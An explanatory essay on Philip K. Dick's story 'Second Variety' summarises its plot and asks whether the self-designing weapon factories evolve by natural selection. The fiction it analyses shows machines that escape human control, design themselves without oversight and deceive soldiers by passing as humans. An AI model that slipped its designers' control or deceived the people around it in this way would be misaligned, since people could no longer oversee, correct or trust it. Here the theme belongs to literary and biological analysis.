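# Self-redesigning killer machines in Philip K. Dick's "Second Variety"

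## What happens in "Second Variety"?

"Second Variety" is a science fiction story by the American writer Philip K. Dick (1928–1982). It is set on an Earth that six years of war between the Soviet Union and the United Nations have turned to ash. The UN's only remaining weapon that works is a small killing robot that its soldiers call a claw. Automatic factories deep underground build the claws, and no human being goes near them. An American officer learns that the factories have begun to design their own robots, and that the new robots pass for human beings. In the last lines he realises that at least one type carries a weapon meant for use against the others.

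Dick had only just begun to publish when he wrote "Second Variety". His literary agency received the manuscript on 3 October 1952, according to the entry *Second Variety* in an online chronology of his fiction. The story came out seven months later, in the May 1953 issue of *Space Science Fiction*, a digest-sized American magazine that ran for eight issues between May 1952 and September 1953, according to the entry *Space Science Fiction* in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction. Lester del Rey edited the magazine and John Raymond published it. Alex Ebel drew both the cover and the pictures for Dick's story, according to the contents list in Larque Press' *Space Science Fiction No. 6* (2019). A reviewer at the blog SFF Remembrance recommends a copy without the pictures because they give away the story's two biggest surprises.

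"Second Variety" is a long short story of about 15,000 words. It appeared in an anthology of the year's best in 1954, in Dick's collection *The Variable Man* in 1957 and in Kingsley Amis and Robert Conquest's *Spectrum II* in 1962. Much later it was nominated for a Retro-Hugo, a retrospective version of the award that science fiction fans vote on each year, but lost to a story by James Blish. The film *Screamers* (1995) is loosely based on it.

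### The war and the claws

*Second Variety* (Dick, 1953) tells the history of the war in a few paragraphs, as the thoughts of its main character, Major Joseph Hendricks. The Soviet Union struck first and destroyed most of North America. Disc-shaped bombers had already been circling overhead for years, and they began to come down on Russia within hours of the loss of Washington. During the first year, the governments of the American bloc moved to a base beneath the moon's surface. During the second, Soviet parachutists began to land, wearing the first effective anti-radiation gear, and what remained of American industry followed the governments to the moon.

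The troops stayed behind, scattered through ruins, sewers and cellars. Apart from a few projectiles a day from the moon, almost nothing stood in the invaders' way, and for practical purposes the Soviet side had won. Europe was a slag heap. (The action itself takes place in what used to be Normandy, a fact that Hendricks mentions only halfway through.)

In the opening scene, a lieutenant remarks that the UN has used the claws for almost a year, which puts their arrival some five years into the war. They are made far underground, behind the Soviet lines, in old plants that once produced atomic projectiles. The first models were slow, and Soviet soldiers shot them nearly as fast as they surfaced. Later ones were faster and larger. Some had feelers, some flew and a few jumped. Technicians on the moon worked to make the designs more intricate. Small claws learned to burrow into the ash and wait.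 Eventually they began to slip into Soviet bunkers whenever someone raised the lid for air, and one claw inside was enough, because others followed.

By the time the story opens, the claws repair themselves and automatic machinery makes new ones without supervision. People think the factories are too dangerous to approach. Hendricks, who has not been outside for months, keeps seeing types of claw he does not recognise.

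Claws find their prey by the warmth of a living body, so they cannot tell one army from the other, and they will also attack a rat. Each UN soldier wears a tab, a metal band at the wrist that gives off short, hard radiation and disables nearby claws. If he loses it, they will attack him too. Early on, a corporal named Leone walks up to a corpse that claws are dismembering. Some of them stiffen and the rest draw back, and when he leaves they go on with the work.

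### The plot

A Russian runner climbs alone toward a UN bunker around midday, and the two soldiers on watch do not bother to shoot him. He destroys one claw before another gets to his throat. A bigger robot with eyes on stalks then directs the small ones as they saw up the body and carry it off. Leone finds an aluminium tube in the dead man's hand. It holds a message from the Soviet command asking the UN to send one officer, senior enough to discuss policy, on a matter of grave urgency. Hendricks gets approval from a general at the Moon Base and decides to go himself.

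On the way, Hendricks meets a boy with a teddy bear in the ruins of a town. The boy looks about eight but says he is thirteen. He says his name is David Edward Derring and that his parents died six years ago in the blast. He wants to come along. Hendricks tries to leave him with some tins of food, then gives in. David hardly speaks, never admits to being tired, and hands back the bread and mutton that Hendricks offers him. Hendricks explains each oddity by supposing that radiation has stunted the child, that he is a mutant who needs special food, or that this is simply how children are now.

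Close to the Soviet lines, two soldiers and a woman appear on a ridge. The soldiers fire past Hendricks and blow the boy to pieces. A metal wheel rolls out of the remains, which also contain relays and wiring. David was a robot that was following Hendricks so that he would take it into a bunker.

The three strangers hurry him down a manhole into a cellar. The men are Rudi Maxer, a Pole, and Klaus Epstein, an Austrian, both conscripts in the Soviet army. The woman, Tasso, says she is Russian and eighteen. They explain that Rudi and Klaus survived because they had slipped away to visit her (for sex, as the text makes fairly plain) when the machines took the Soviet forward command bunker that day.

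Rudi explains the message to Hendricks. About a week earlier, the Soviet side had discovered that the underground factories were producing new types on their own. The type later called Variety One was a wounded soldier who knocked at bunkers and begged to come in. It overran the whole northern wing of the Soviet front before anyone understood what was happening. The command knew of no other type when it sent the runner. A few hours later the Davids arrived. Soldiers brought one in and tried to feed it, and it let hundreds more into the bunker. Tabs don't protect against the new types, because they are lined with lead.

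Two bent metal plates on the cellar wall show the type numbers of the machines they came from. The plate from a Wounded Soldier reads I-V, and the one from a David reads III-V. There must therefore be a Second Variety, but nobody in the cellar admits to knowing what it looks like.

After dark, Hendricks goes up to radio his own bunker and gets only static. He wonders aloud whether the machines are the beginning of a new species that will come after man. Rudi disagrees and calls them "machines with a job." Back in the cellar, Tasso lies down in the second room, and Hendricks talks with her for a few minutes. When he comes out, Klaus is holding Rudi against the wall with a pistol to his stomach. Klaus says that Rudi is the Second Variety and shoots him.

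Tasso makes them look at Rudi's body, which is bone, flesh and blood. Klaus says he thought he heard Rudi whirr. Tasso does not believe him. She thinks he had a good reason to kill Rudi, perhaps that Rudi had learned something about him, and she reaches for a rifle. Hendricks blames nerves and forbids any more shooting. He tries the radio again, and a faint voice answers this time, identifying itself as Lieutenant Scott and saying that all is well. It fades before Hendricks can tell whether he recognizes it.

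On the second day they walk back to the UN lines. Hendricks estimates the distance at three or four miles, but the trip lasts from early morning to sunset. They all suspect one another. Klaus asks Hendricks how he met the David, and Tasso calmly remarks that Klaus thinks Hendricks is the Second Variety. She adds that each variety comes from a different factory and that they do not seem to work together. When both men ask how she knows so much, she says she has observed the machines.

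Hendricks approaches the bunker alone, wearing his tab. Older claws gather behind him and stop when he stops. A cold voice answers over the radio as Scott, then as Leone when Hendricks asks for him. It answers every order with "Come down." When Hendricks puts a foot on the first step, two identical Davids climb toward him.

Hendricks shoots them and runs. More Davids pour out in groups, with Wounded Soldiers among them, and one David drops its teddy bear, which bounds toward him on its own. Meanwhile, small claws stream up the rise toward Klaus and Tasso. Tasso pulls Hendricks behind a ruined wall, takes a globe from her belt and throws it at the bunker entrance. The explosion disables most of the machines but leaves Hendricks with a useless arm and internal injuries. Tasso drags him away and abandons Klaus, who is surrounded by claws.

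A little later Klaus limps after them, and Tasso fires at once. Gears and wheels fly out of his chest, but he keeps walking for a moment. "Now you understand why he killed Rudi," she tells Hendricks, who concludes that Klaus was the Second Variety. He asks where she got such a bomb. "We designed it," she says, and tells him not to underestimate "our technology," which at this point sounds like a boast about Soviet engineering.

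She thinks they have about three hours before other machines arrive, and she presses Hendricks for a way to the Moon Base. Half dazed, he remembers an emergency rocket hidden beneath a ruined well for the senior officer's escape. They reach it soon after dawn on the third day. Its lock responds only to Hendricks, and the rocket has only one seat.

Tasso intends to take the ship, and when Hendricks lunges, she knocks him down with the butt of her gun. But she does not know where the moon base is, and he will die if nobody comes back for him, so he scratches a map of the moon in the ash and tells her the signal, which is a red flare and a green one, then two reds. In return, she promises to send help. She admires the ship's workmanship, tosses him a pistol and takes off.

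Hendricks wanders back the way they came and finds the wreck of Klaus. The fall has broken open the head, and a type plate inside gives Klaus's number as four. There are more types than anyone in the cellar thought, and the second is still unaccounted for.

Three Davids, a Wounded Soldier and two Tassos walking side by side come toward him over the ash. He shoots the two Tassos, but five or six more come up the rise in a line. The Second Variety is on its way to the Moon Base by rocket, with the code he gave it. As the machines reach for him, he notices that each Tasso wears the same bomb on her belt. He works out that one of the factories must have designed the bomb, without human involvement, to destroy the other varieties. He feels a little better at the thought that the machines are already arming against each other, and the story ends with the rocket still in flight.

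### Which characters are machines

David, Klaus and Tasso are robots. Rudi is human, as his remains prove, and so is Hendricks, whose point of view the story follows nearly throughout. The table lists the older claws and the four varieties in numerical order.

| Machine | Number | Disguise | How it gets in | How people find it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older claws | None given | None: metal spheres with blades, and larger forms with feelers or eyestalks | Slip into a bunker when someone raises the lid | Recognisable as machines on sight |
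| Wounded Soldier | One (plate reads I-V) | A huge soldier with one leg, a crutch and an arm in a sling | Knocks and begs for shelter | Only after the northern wing has fallen; soldiers later shoot one and keep its plate |
| Tasso | Two (no plate seen) | A slim young woman in Soviet army clothes | Lives near a bunker and receives its soldiers; wins Hendricks's trust and takes his rocket | Identical copies walk up to Hendricks |
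| David | Three (plate reads III-V) | A stunted orphan with a teddy bear | Asks to come along, then lets the others in | Soldiers blow one apart in front of Hendricks |
| Klaus | Four (plate reads IV–IV) | An Austrian conscript in the Soviet army | Passes as a comrade of the bunker's soldiers | Tasso shoots him; Hendricks reads the plate the next morning |

Klaus's plate should read IV-V, judging by the plates on the cellar wall, but it does not. Nothing in the magazine text explains the difference, which may be a printer's error. Hendricks never sees Tasso's plate. He knows that One, Three and Four belong to others and that a Second Variety should exist, so when her doubles appear, he concludes by elimination that she is number two.

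Some of the disguises are better than others. David refuses food and can barely keep up a conversation. Klaus smokes, sweats and goes pale, and Tasso drinks coffee and repeatedly asks for American cigarettes. Rudi, who stood guard and played cards with Klaus, gives no sign of doubting that Klaus is a fellow soldier before the pistol comes out.

This affects how far to trust what the characters report, because much of the information about the factories comes from Klaus and Tasso. Rudi, the human witness, says that the factories have begun to make up their own designs. Klaus says that each kind was better than the last and got further into the Soviet lines, and that the new types have lead linings. He also took the photographs of the Davids that Hendricks examines in the cellar. Hendricks knows for himself that claws home in on warmth and that the plants run unattended. But Tasso is the one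 who says that each variety comes from a separate factory, with little communication between them. She says this while trying to keep Hendricks under suspicion, and no human character who might know ever confirms it.

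## How do the factories arrive at new designs?

No character in "Second Variety" enters an underground factory, so the reader has to infer the design process from the machines that come out, Hendricks's memories of the war, and the accounts of three people in a cellar, two of whom turn out to be machines. The process seems to pass through three stages. Technicians design the machines in the first stage and the factories design them in the last, but in the middle stage it is hard to tell who does.

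### Technicians on the moon

At first, people design the claws. The technicians on the moon vary the design, and the factories on Earth build the new versions. The technicians presumably judge the results too, since nobody else could.

It is less clear what they hear from the battlefield. Hendricks's command bunker has a screen link to the Moon Base, and he soon reaches a general when he calls about the runner. A report on the claws' performance could travel the same way, but Dick never shows one. Instead, the soldiers trade stories. Eric, a soldier on watch in the opening scene, has heard from "a buddy" that a large claw killed a whole platoon in a Soviet bunker the week before. Still, the first claws were too slow and the next ones were faster, so someone on the moon probably knew what was going wrong.

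Hendricks recalls that some of the little claws "were learning to hide themselves" in the ash. If he means this literally, claws could change their behaviour in the field without a new blueprint, and improvement never depended wholly on the technicians. But he may be speaking loosely, and nothing else in the story shows which he means.

The designers are on the moon, while the plants lie deep underground behind the Soviet lines. Dick does not explain how a new design gets from one to the other. A signal seems more likely than a courier, who would have to cross enemy ground. If the designs were sent by signal, the plants had to turn instructions into working machines with nobody there almost from the beginning.

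### Repair and manufacture without people

By the time Hendricks sets out for the Soviet lines, the factories run unattended. He thinks of the latest designs as faster, more complex and more efficient, but doesn't think of them as anyone's work. Technicians on the moon may still be sending plans, or the factories may have already started designing on their own. On the way he passes a squat robot with waving arms, a type he has never seen before. Like any soldier on the surface, he has no way to tell whether the design came from the moon or from a factory.

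People in this period judge the designs only by how the war is going. Hendricks reflects that the machines "seemed to be doing all right" and have apparently won. This coarse test can show that claws kill Soviet soldiers, but not what the plants are making or why.

Hendricks says people withdrew because going near the factories was too risky and nobody wanted to be around them. They did not withdraw out of trust in the machines. Yet Leone, protected by his tab, walks up to a crowd of claws in the first scene. A technician with a tab might have inspected a plant if he could have got past the Soviet army, but nobody in the story mentions trying.

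The men in the bunker don't much like looking at the claws either. Lieutenant Scott pushes the view sight away in disgust. Eric says the claws give him the creeps, and Hendricks says there is something wrong with them and he wishes nobody had invented them. Both are told that the Russians would have invented them if their own side hadn't. Hendricks adds that the claws seem to be winning the war.

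The tab is also the only means of control that any character mentions. It protects one soldier from nearby claws but doesn't affect what the factories build, and no one mentions a way to switch a factory off.

The Soviet command notices the change before the UN does, because its own bunkers are falling. Its message reaches the UN in the fist of a man whom UN claws have just killed. The Soviets do not state the subject in the note. Hendricks and General Thompson discuss whether it might be a trap, but neither mentions the factories.

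### Designs of the factories' own

Rudi says that the Soviet side found out about a week ago that the claws were making up new designs. The designing must have started before that, and the type numbers give a rough idea of how much earlier. Klaus is number four, and Rudi already treats him as an old comrade, says they both knew the dead runner, and talks of earlier visits to Tasso's cellar. If the numbers follow the order of design, then a factory had designed David, number three, before Klaus joined Rudi's unit, although the forward command met its first David only that day. This suggests that the factories had been designing for weeks without either army noticing, but the argument is loose because Rudi never says how long he has known Klaus.

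Dick's wording shifts on who designs the new machines. Rudi says that the claws are making up the designs, down in the factories. Tasso says "We designed it" of her bomb. In his last moments Hendricks credits the bomb to one of the underground factories, then to the Second Variety, then simply to "they". In the line that introduces the story in the magazine, the claws themselves begin to imitate their creators. The reviewer at SFF Remembrance takes the claws to run the factories, where they build and program more of their kind. That is possible, but nobody in the story sees a claw at work in a plant. Hendricks's fullest statement is that a factory designed the bomb "apart from all human contact", so it seems simplest to treat the factory as the designer.

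No one is left to judge the designs, but one speaker in the cellar says that the new machines are still carrying out the original idea of tracking down life wherever they find it. Klaus comes nearest to describing a test for new designs when he says that successive kinds got closer, past the defences and into the lines. The technicians wanted claws that killed, but they also wanted their own soldiers to live, and the tab was the compromise. The factories now design without the technicians and seem to have dropped the aim of protecting soldiers while keeping the aim of killing.

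### What comes back from the battlefield

The factories could use the results of one model to design the next, or they could work from what they already have and send out models without receiving any information about what happened to them. The story contains several apparent signs of feedback, but most show only that feedback was possible.

The best physical clue is the lead lining that, according to Klaus, protects the new varieties from tabs. Nobody in the story finds any lead, and when Hendricks examines Klaus's remains, he notices a metal hull and aluminium ribs. But the new varieties do ignore tabs. When Hendricks goes back to his bunker, the old claws halt a few feet from him and the Davids charge. A new model that defeats the tabs that held back the old ones looks as if somebody designed it to solve a known problem.

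But the factory need not have learned of the problem in the field. The UN made both the tabs and the first claws, so any plant that still held the specifications of the old models could have known that hard radiation disables them. The lead might also be there to let machines cross radioactive ground, with immunity to tabs as a side benefit. Characters talk of radiation pools, and a wrecked tank sets Hendricks's counter clicking. The lining therefore shows that the designer had information about an obstacle, but not where that information came from.

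In Eric's story about the platoon, the large claw "came back with--with remains," so some claws survive an attack and return from it. This was one of the big ones with eyes on stalks, so it could have brought back a record of the inside of a Soviet bunker. But Eric did not see it himself, and as far as anyone knows the claw came back to somewhere near the UN lines, where a soldier could look at it. The episode is consistent with claws reporting to a factory, but it doesn't show one doing so.

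The story also doesn't establish why the claws collect bodies. When they carry off the runner in pieces, the soldiers are disgusted but not surprised, so this must be routine. A weapon has no obvious use for a corpse. A factory planning to imitate soldiers would have one, since a body shows what skin, hair and uniforms look like, and the varieties reproduce all three. Dick may well have intended this reading, but no one follows the claws to see where they take the remains. They could be clearing the ground so that the next man gets no warning, or collecting material for some purpose unrelated to disguise.

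Klaus's guess about the missing type is weaker still. Looking at the plates on the cellar wall, he suggests that the Second Variety was abandoned, or didn't work. If he were right, the factories would be testing designs and dropping the failures, and that would be feedback of the plainest sort. He is wrong. The Second Variety is in the room, and it works better than anything else in the story. Dick never shows a type that a factory has withdrawn. The small metal spheres still swarm around the bunkers a year after they first appeared, and Wounded Soldiers are still walking about a week after the Soviet side identified them. (They may have been worth using on the UN side, which had never heard of them.)

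The remaining evidence is the bomb on Tasso's belt. Hendricks concludes that its designer knew about the David, the Wounded Soldier and the Klaus. If he is right, information about what other factories had made must have reached the designer somehow. This is better evidence of returning information than anything involving lead or corpses, but it rests on the reasoning of an injured man in the last minute of his life. It also concerns rival machines, so it does not show that a factory ever learned from the behaviour of a human sentry.

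On balance, the clues support a designer with a fixed aim and some knowledge of what stands in the way. There is much weaker support for the idea that it studies each attack and corrects its next model, though most readers probably come away with that impression.

### Whom to believe

Much of what the story says about how the factories arrive at new designs depends on which character is speaking. The table lists the main claims about the factories alongside anything else in the story that bears on them.

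| Claim | Speaker | What else bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| The claws make up new designs in the factories | Rudi, human | The varieties exist, and no one on the UN side recognises them |
| Each kind was better than the last | Klaus, machine | Hendricks remembers steady improvement in the early claws; nobody compares the varieties fairly |
| The new varieties have lead linings | Klaus, machine | Tabs fail against them, but nobody finds the lead |
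| Each variety comes from a different factory, with little communication between varieties | Tasso, machine | Different varieties appear together twice |
| A factory designed the bomb without human involvement | Hendricks, human | Every Tasso he sees carries one |

It's reasonable to start by trusting the humans over the machines, but even an honest human like Rudi may not know much. He is a conscripted corporal who is apparently repeating the official account, since Klaus mentions that their commissar handed out photographs of the Wounded Soldier "with an explanation." We can trust Rudi that the Soviet command believed the factories were designing on their own, but he doesn't say how the command worked this out.

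Klaus is a robot posing as a human, but his claim that the tabs fail is more credible than that would suggest. He makes most of his statements about the claws in front of Rudi, who had the same briefing and could have contradicted him. Some of the statements also work against the machines. A robot that wanted Hendricks to walk into an occupied bunker had no reason to tell him that his tab was useless. Klaus's remark that each kind was better than the last is less credible, at least for the varieties. He calls David the most effective, but the Wounded Soldier had taken the whole northern wing of the front.

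Tasso, the last source, makes her claim about separate factories on the second day, when Rudi is dead and the only human listener is Hendricks, who knows nothing about it. She came out of a factory herself, so she may be the best-informed speaker in the story on this point, but Hendricks can't separate what she knows from what she wants him to think. She also says the varieties don't seem to work together, which looks false. Davids and Wounded Soldiers pour out of the same bunker that evening, and on the last morning two Tassos walk behind three Davids and a Wounded Soldier without firing on each other. This makes her a poor witness, though it doesn't disprove separate factories, since machines from different plants could still cooperate in the field.

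### The numbers on the plates

Hendricks reads three type plates himself, so they should be firmer evidence than anything he hears. The Wounded Soldier's plate reads I-V, David's reads III-V, and Klaus's, in the magazine version, reads IV–IV.

The V almost certainly stands for "Variety". The characters read the plates that way without discussing it, as when Hendricks finds Klaus's plate and thinks "Fourth Variety". V could also be the Roman numeral five, which would make the Wounded Soldier one of five and David three of five, with a fifth type still to come. No character considers this, and it doesn't fit Klaus's plate, which would then mean four of four.

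The number on Klaus's plate in the magazine version is probably a mistake. *Complete Stories 3* has IV-V at the same point, which fits the other two plates. Either Dick typed the numeral twice or the printer set it twice, and the corrected reading doesn't show which. Hendricks goes pale at the number but sees nothing odd in its format, which counts against the alternative explanation that a separate factory stamped its plates in its own style. That explanation would preserve the magazine's version and even help Tasso's case.

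The correction doesn't explain the numbering. The plates are numbered one, three, and four, and Tasso is the missing two. If four factories were working with little contact, we would expect each to call its first human type number one. Consecutive numbers with no repeats suggest a common register, either a list that every factory can consult or an authority that assigns the next number.

Separate factories could still share a numbering system. Even with "little communication", they could exchange something as simple as a number, or they might have kept a system from the days when people ran them. Alternatively, one plant might make every type, in which case Tasso is wrong or lying. Dick doesn't say which explanation is right, and the numbers don't settle it, because factories could share a list of types without designing them together.

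The same volume prints a sequel, "Jon's World", which Dick wrote just after "Second Variety", according to The World Dick Made's *Jon's World*. Two men in a time machine look down on a column of fifty or sixty Wounded Soldiers late in the war. One of them, Caleb Ryan, assumes they all came from the same underground plant and the same dies. This agrees with Tasso, but Dick doesn't add that the other types came from elsewhere. Ryan also knows of only four types, though the machines have held the Earth for some time by then. If he is right, the factories that had produced four human disguises in less than a year never produced a fifth. A sequel is uncertain evidence about the earlier story, but this one suggests that Dick didn't imagine the factories designing new types endlessly.

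The best explanation of the numbered plates may be that Dick needed them for the plot. The people in the cellar know that a type is missing only because the numbers are consecutive, and the missing type gives the story its mystery and its title.

### What Dick never explains

Dick doesn't say how a factory invents anything. The plants used to make atomic projectiles, and Hendricks thinks of them as stamping out claws, which is manufacture rather than design. The only artificial brains anyone describes are inside the robots. In the sequel, a scientist called Schonerman did most of his work on the artificial brain between 2030 and 2037, several years before the government decided to use it in the war. His work explains why the claws are intelligent, but not how a factory could design new ones. Ryan repeats the first story's ambiguity when he says the claws design their own new types.

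He also does not explain how a factory could find out what a wounded soldier or a lost child means to a sentry. The claws hunt by warmth, and a warmth sensor cannot detect pity. The larger ones have eyes and might have watched men carry in their wounded, but no character suggests this. The factory also had to give David language, a full name, and a story about parents who died in the blast six years ago, a date that fits the length of the war. It could not have learned any of this from a corpse in pieces.

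It is also unclear whether the factories can build more factories. A Vanderbilt University library exhibition page says the story is about "self-replicating machines", and Rudi comes close to the same idea when he tells Hendricks that the UN let the claws stamp and repair themselves. But the claws come from factories, and no one in the story sees a claw build another claw or a factory build another factory. No one says where the plants get their metal, either. The only plants Hendricks knows about are old munitions works, which people built before the claws existed.

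## Is this evolution by natural selection?

On the first night, Hendricks wonders aloud whether the new varieties are the start of a new species. He uses the word "evolution" and speaks of "the race to come after man." Rudi answers that no race comes after man. He says the Americans built the claws to destroy, and that destroying is all they can do. Hendricks grants that it looks that way now, but thinks other abilities might show once there are no people left to kill. Rudi complains that he talks as if they were alive, and Hendricks asks whether they aren't. After a silence, Rudi repeats that they are machines. Klaus, who is himself a machine, then tells Hendricks to get on with his radio call.

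Hendricks and Rudi are arguing about what the machines are and what will become of them, but neither says in this exchange how a new design comes about. Hendricks seems to use "evolution" to mean that one dominant kind of creature replaces another, which could happen by any route, including deliberate manufacture. Darwin proposed a particular route, natural selection, in which a population changes because heritable differences affect how many copies each variant leaves. Hendricks could therefore be right about the future of the Earth even if the claws don't evolve by natural selection. Rudi's objection doesn't settle whether they do, since natural selection doesn't require living things.

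### The conditions for natural selection

In *The Units of Selection* (1970), the geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to three principles. First, the individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour. Second, different kinds of individuals survive and reproduce at different rates. Third, parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations, so fitness (success at leaving descendants) is heritable. Lewontin argues that a population will evolve while all three principles hold.

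Lewontin specifies no mechanism of inheritance and says that cultural transmission would work as well as genes, so a blueprint in a factory could also count. He doesn't require scarcity either. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use are still under natural selection if one divides faster than the other, so the claws would not need to compete for metal or victims. He also applies his principles to molecules, cells and populations as well as to animals.

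Heritable fitness is a stricter requirement than heritable shape, though. Each new Wounded Soldier is built exactly like the last one, but the Soviet troops it meets may already have seen photographs of the type, so the disguise it inherits may not work as well.

The philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, thinks that Lewontin's formulation is perhaps the most cited, and he finds the same core of variation, heredity and differences in fitness in most of its rivals. According to a reader's summary posted in 2008, he complains that people use such lists both to summarise everything that counts as natural selection and to give a recipe for it, without noticing the difference. A recipe describes circumstances sufficient to produce natural selection, but it is an idealisation and may leave out real cases.

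The story leaves a lot out, but if the factories met every condition in a sound recipe for evolution by natural selection, we could still conclude that their designs would evolve. If they fail to meet one, selection may still be going on, and we have to look at what is missing.

### What is the reproducing unit?

Variation is the easiest condition to find. There are spheres, larger claws with feelers or eyestalks, claws that fly, a few that jump, and then the soldier, the boy, the woman and Klaus. But these differences are all between types, and machines of the same type are identical as far as anyone can see. Klaus compares the Davids to ants, and Tasso jokes that they are ideal communist citizens because they are interchangeable. In most animal populations, selection acts on small differences between members of the same kind. No David has an advantage over another, so selection among the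 human-looking machines could only favour or reject a whole type.

Whether there is heredity depends on what we count as the parent. A single claw, the obvious candidate, does not qualify because it has no offspring. As far as we know, a David that overruns a bunker does nothing to produce another David. Lewontin describes a comparable case in the chemistry before life. On the view he reports, the first complex molecules formed without any information from existing molecules, so there was no reproduction, no heredity and no possibility of natural selection. The same applies to a claw that comes off a production line and contributes nothing to the next one, however clever it is.

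A design does better, since a factory can make thousands of machines from it, and they resemble each other because they share it. The factory does all the work of reproducing the design, but Lewontin accepts a very similar case. He reports experiments by the biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues, who put a single molecule of RNA into a mixture of its chemical building blocks and an enzyme that copies RNA. The RNA could not have copied itself without the enzyme. Copying errors still produced mutants, and under some conditions the mutants multiplied faster and took over. When the experimenters added a substance that interferes with copying, the original RNA took 4.1 minutes to double, while a resistant mutant took 2.0. Without the substance, both doubled in a minute. Lewontin counts this as natural selection, and in the story a factory could play the part of the enzyme.

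Philosophers of biology divide these roles between replicators and interactors. A replicator is the thing that gets copied. An interactor, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection*, is the thing that interacts as a whole with its environment and whose success or failure determines how much copying happens. Here the design would be the replicator and the individual claw the interactor. In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), Godfrey-Smith uses the term "scaffolded reproducers" for things such as viruses, which rely on outside machinery to copy them. A claw design would be one too, because it would rely on a munitions plant.

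A virus carries its own instructions into the cell that copies it, so a virus that infects more cells gets copied more. No one in the story sees a claw carry its plan back to a factory, and the factory presumably has the plan already. Something else would have to link a claw's success to the copying of its design.

The remaining candidate for natural selection is the factory. If Tasso is right that each variety comes from a different factory, then the factories differ, and one that made better weapons might have more descendants, meaning new factories copied from it. But nobody in the story mentions a new factory, so there is no sign that any factory has descendants.

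| Candidate | Does it vary? | Do copies resemble an original? | Does success lead to more copies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single claw | Yes, between types | It leaves no copies of its own | No |
| Design | Yes | Yes, apparently exactly | Unknown |
| Factory | Perhaps, if Tasso is right | No factory copies itself in the story | No sign of it |

### How far does "self-replicating" fit?

Like the Vanderbilt exhibition page, the artificial-life researchers Taylor and Dorin (2018) link the story with self-replication. In *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, they consider it the most explicit exploration of machine self-reproduction and evolution in early science fiction. Their *Rise of the Self-Replicators* (Taylor and Dorin, 2020) sets out definitions that can be used to check the label.

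Taylor and Dorin define a self-reproducing machine as a machine or manufacturing plant that can collect and process raw materials and build a copy of itself from them, in some range of environments. A standard-replicator makes faithful copies of itself. An evo-replicator can also pass on heritable changes, so its descendants may evolve by natural selection. A maker-replicator can manufacture other useful products as well as copies of itself. The categories can overlap. The mathematician John von Neumann was interested in machines that would do all of this, which Taylor and Dorin call evo-maker-replicators.

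A claw is none of these things. It repairs itself, but repair doesn't produce a second machine. The factory is a maker, since it builds many different products, but it isn't a replicator unless it can also build factories. Taylor and Dorin stress that no machine reproduces entirely by itself, since it always depends on its surroundings, and they allow for groups of machines that collectively build a copy of every member. The plants and claws together could be such a group, but only if they build new factories. Otherwise the group lacks what Taylor and Dorin call production closure, the ability to construct every one of its own components. It may also lack material closure, the ability to gather all its raw materials.

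The label fits in a looser sense, because production of the claws sustains itself. Machines make them without people, and if everyone vanished, the factories would presumably still be making claws the next morning. Production would last until a factory wore out beyond repair.

Taylor and Dorin also treat self-designing machines as a separate idea, which fits the story better. A parent machine deliberately designs an improved form for its offspring instead of relying on lucky mutations. They group "Second Variety" with earlier stories of this kind, and they know of no serious scientific investigation of the idea. The words "parent" and "offspring" are still a little misleading. Taylor and Dorin write that the robots learn to design their own offspring, but if the factory is the designer, it improves the claws and, as far as we can tell, never designs a better factory.

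People who work on maker-replicators usually regard evolution as a danger and want safeguards against it, because a machine that develops unexpected abilities may escape its designers' control. In "Second Variety", the UN wanted a system for manufacturing weapons, and no character mentions any precautions against new designs.

### A worked example

Natural selection requires that successful designs be copied more, and it is unclear whether that happens here. A small calculation, using numbers that don't come from Dick, shows how much depends on this condition.

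Suppose a factory makes two designs. A claw of the older design gets into a bunker 2 times in 100, a success rate of 0.02. A claw of the newer design gets in 40 times in 100, a rate of 0.40. The newer design begins as 1% of output. After each round of attacks, the factory divides its next batch between the designs in proportion to how many successes each one had. The newer design's share then changes by this rule:

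new share = old share × success rate ÷ mean success rate

The mean is the average success rate of all the claws in that round. In the first round it is 0.99 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.40, or 0.0238. The newer design's share in the next round is 0.01 × 0.40 ÷ 0.0238, or about 17%.

| | Newer design's share of output | Mean success rate |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1% | 0.024 |
| After one round | 17% | 0.084 |
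| After two rounds | 80% | 0.325 |
| After three rounds | 99% | 0.395 |

Tracking the ratio of new claws to old ones gives the same result more quickly. The newer design is 20 times as successful, so the ratio grows twentyfold in each round, from 1:99 to 20:99, 400:99 and 8,000:99. A twentyfold advantage is very large by the standards of biology. Lewontin mentions evening primroses in which pollen with one version of a gene outcompetes pollen with the other by 2.7 to 1, and even that is enough to cut the losing version to a tenth of its frequency in 2.3 generations.

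The claws become about 17 times as dangerous in three rounds because selection spreads a newer design that already existed at the start. A soldier in a bunker who saw this might well conclude that somebody was inventing better claws. If the best existing design has a success rate of 0.40, the average can't rise above 0.40 without a new design.

Now suppose that the factory ignores results and always makes 1% of each batch to the newer design. After three rounds, or three hundred, the newer design's share is still 1% and the mean success rate is still 0.024. The newer claws still get into bunkers 20 times as often as the older ones, but their success doesn't affect what the factory makes next.

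Survival alone can't make up for this. If a single batch of 1,000 claws attacks and every claw that fails to get in is destroyed, about 24 are left, and 4 of those are of the newer design, which is 17% again. So the first step happens in the field without help from the factory. But with no copying, the expected number of survivors after three attacks is less than one. The factory could even work against selection if it replaced losses like for like, as a supply depot might, because it would build the most replacements for whichever design the enemy destroyed most often.

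The story gives some reason to doubt that the factories build more of the designs that succeed. Selection between rival designs makes the losers rare, and would do so quickly with an advantage anything like the one in the example. In the story, the number of types keeps growing, and the old spheres still attack alongside the Davids. One could reply that the designs don't compete because they do different jobs, with spheres holding the open ground while the human types get into the bunkers. That would be a sensible way to equip an army, but then the variety of claws is no evidence of selection among them.

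### The case for directed design

Selection requires variation, and the harder question is where the new designs come from. In Darwin's theory, variation arises without regard to what would be useful, whereas a designer uses what it knows to work toward a goal. Several features of the human-looking varieties suggest a designer.

The human-looking claws are very different from the older ones, and nobody reports a claw that looks slightly human. Going from a sphere with blades to a talking child would take many changes, and under natural selection each intermediate form would have to do at least about as well as the one before it. It is hard to see how they could, since Klaus says that soldiers could pick off the older claws because they recognised them as robots on sight, and a half-finished boy would presumably have fared no better. A designer can skip the useless intermediate stages and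 send out only the finished version.

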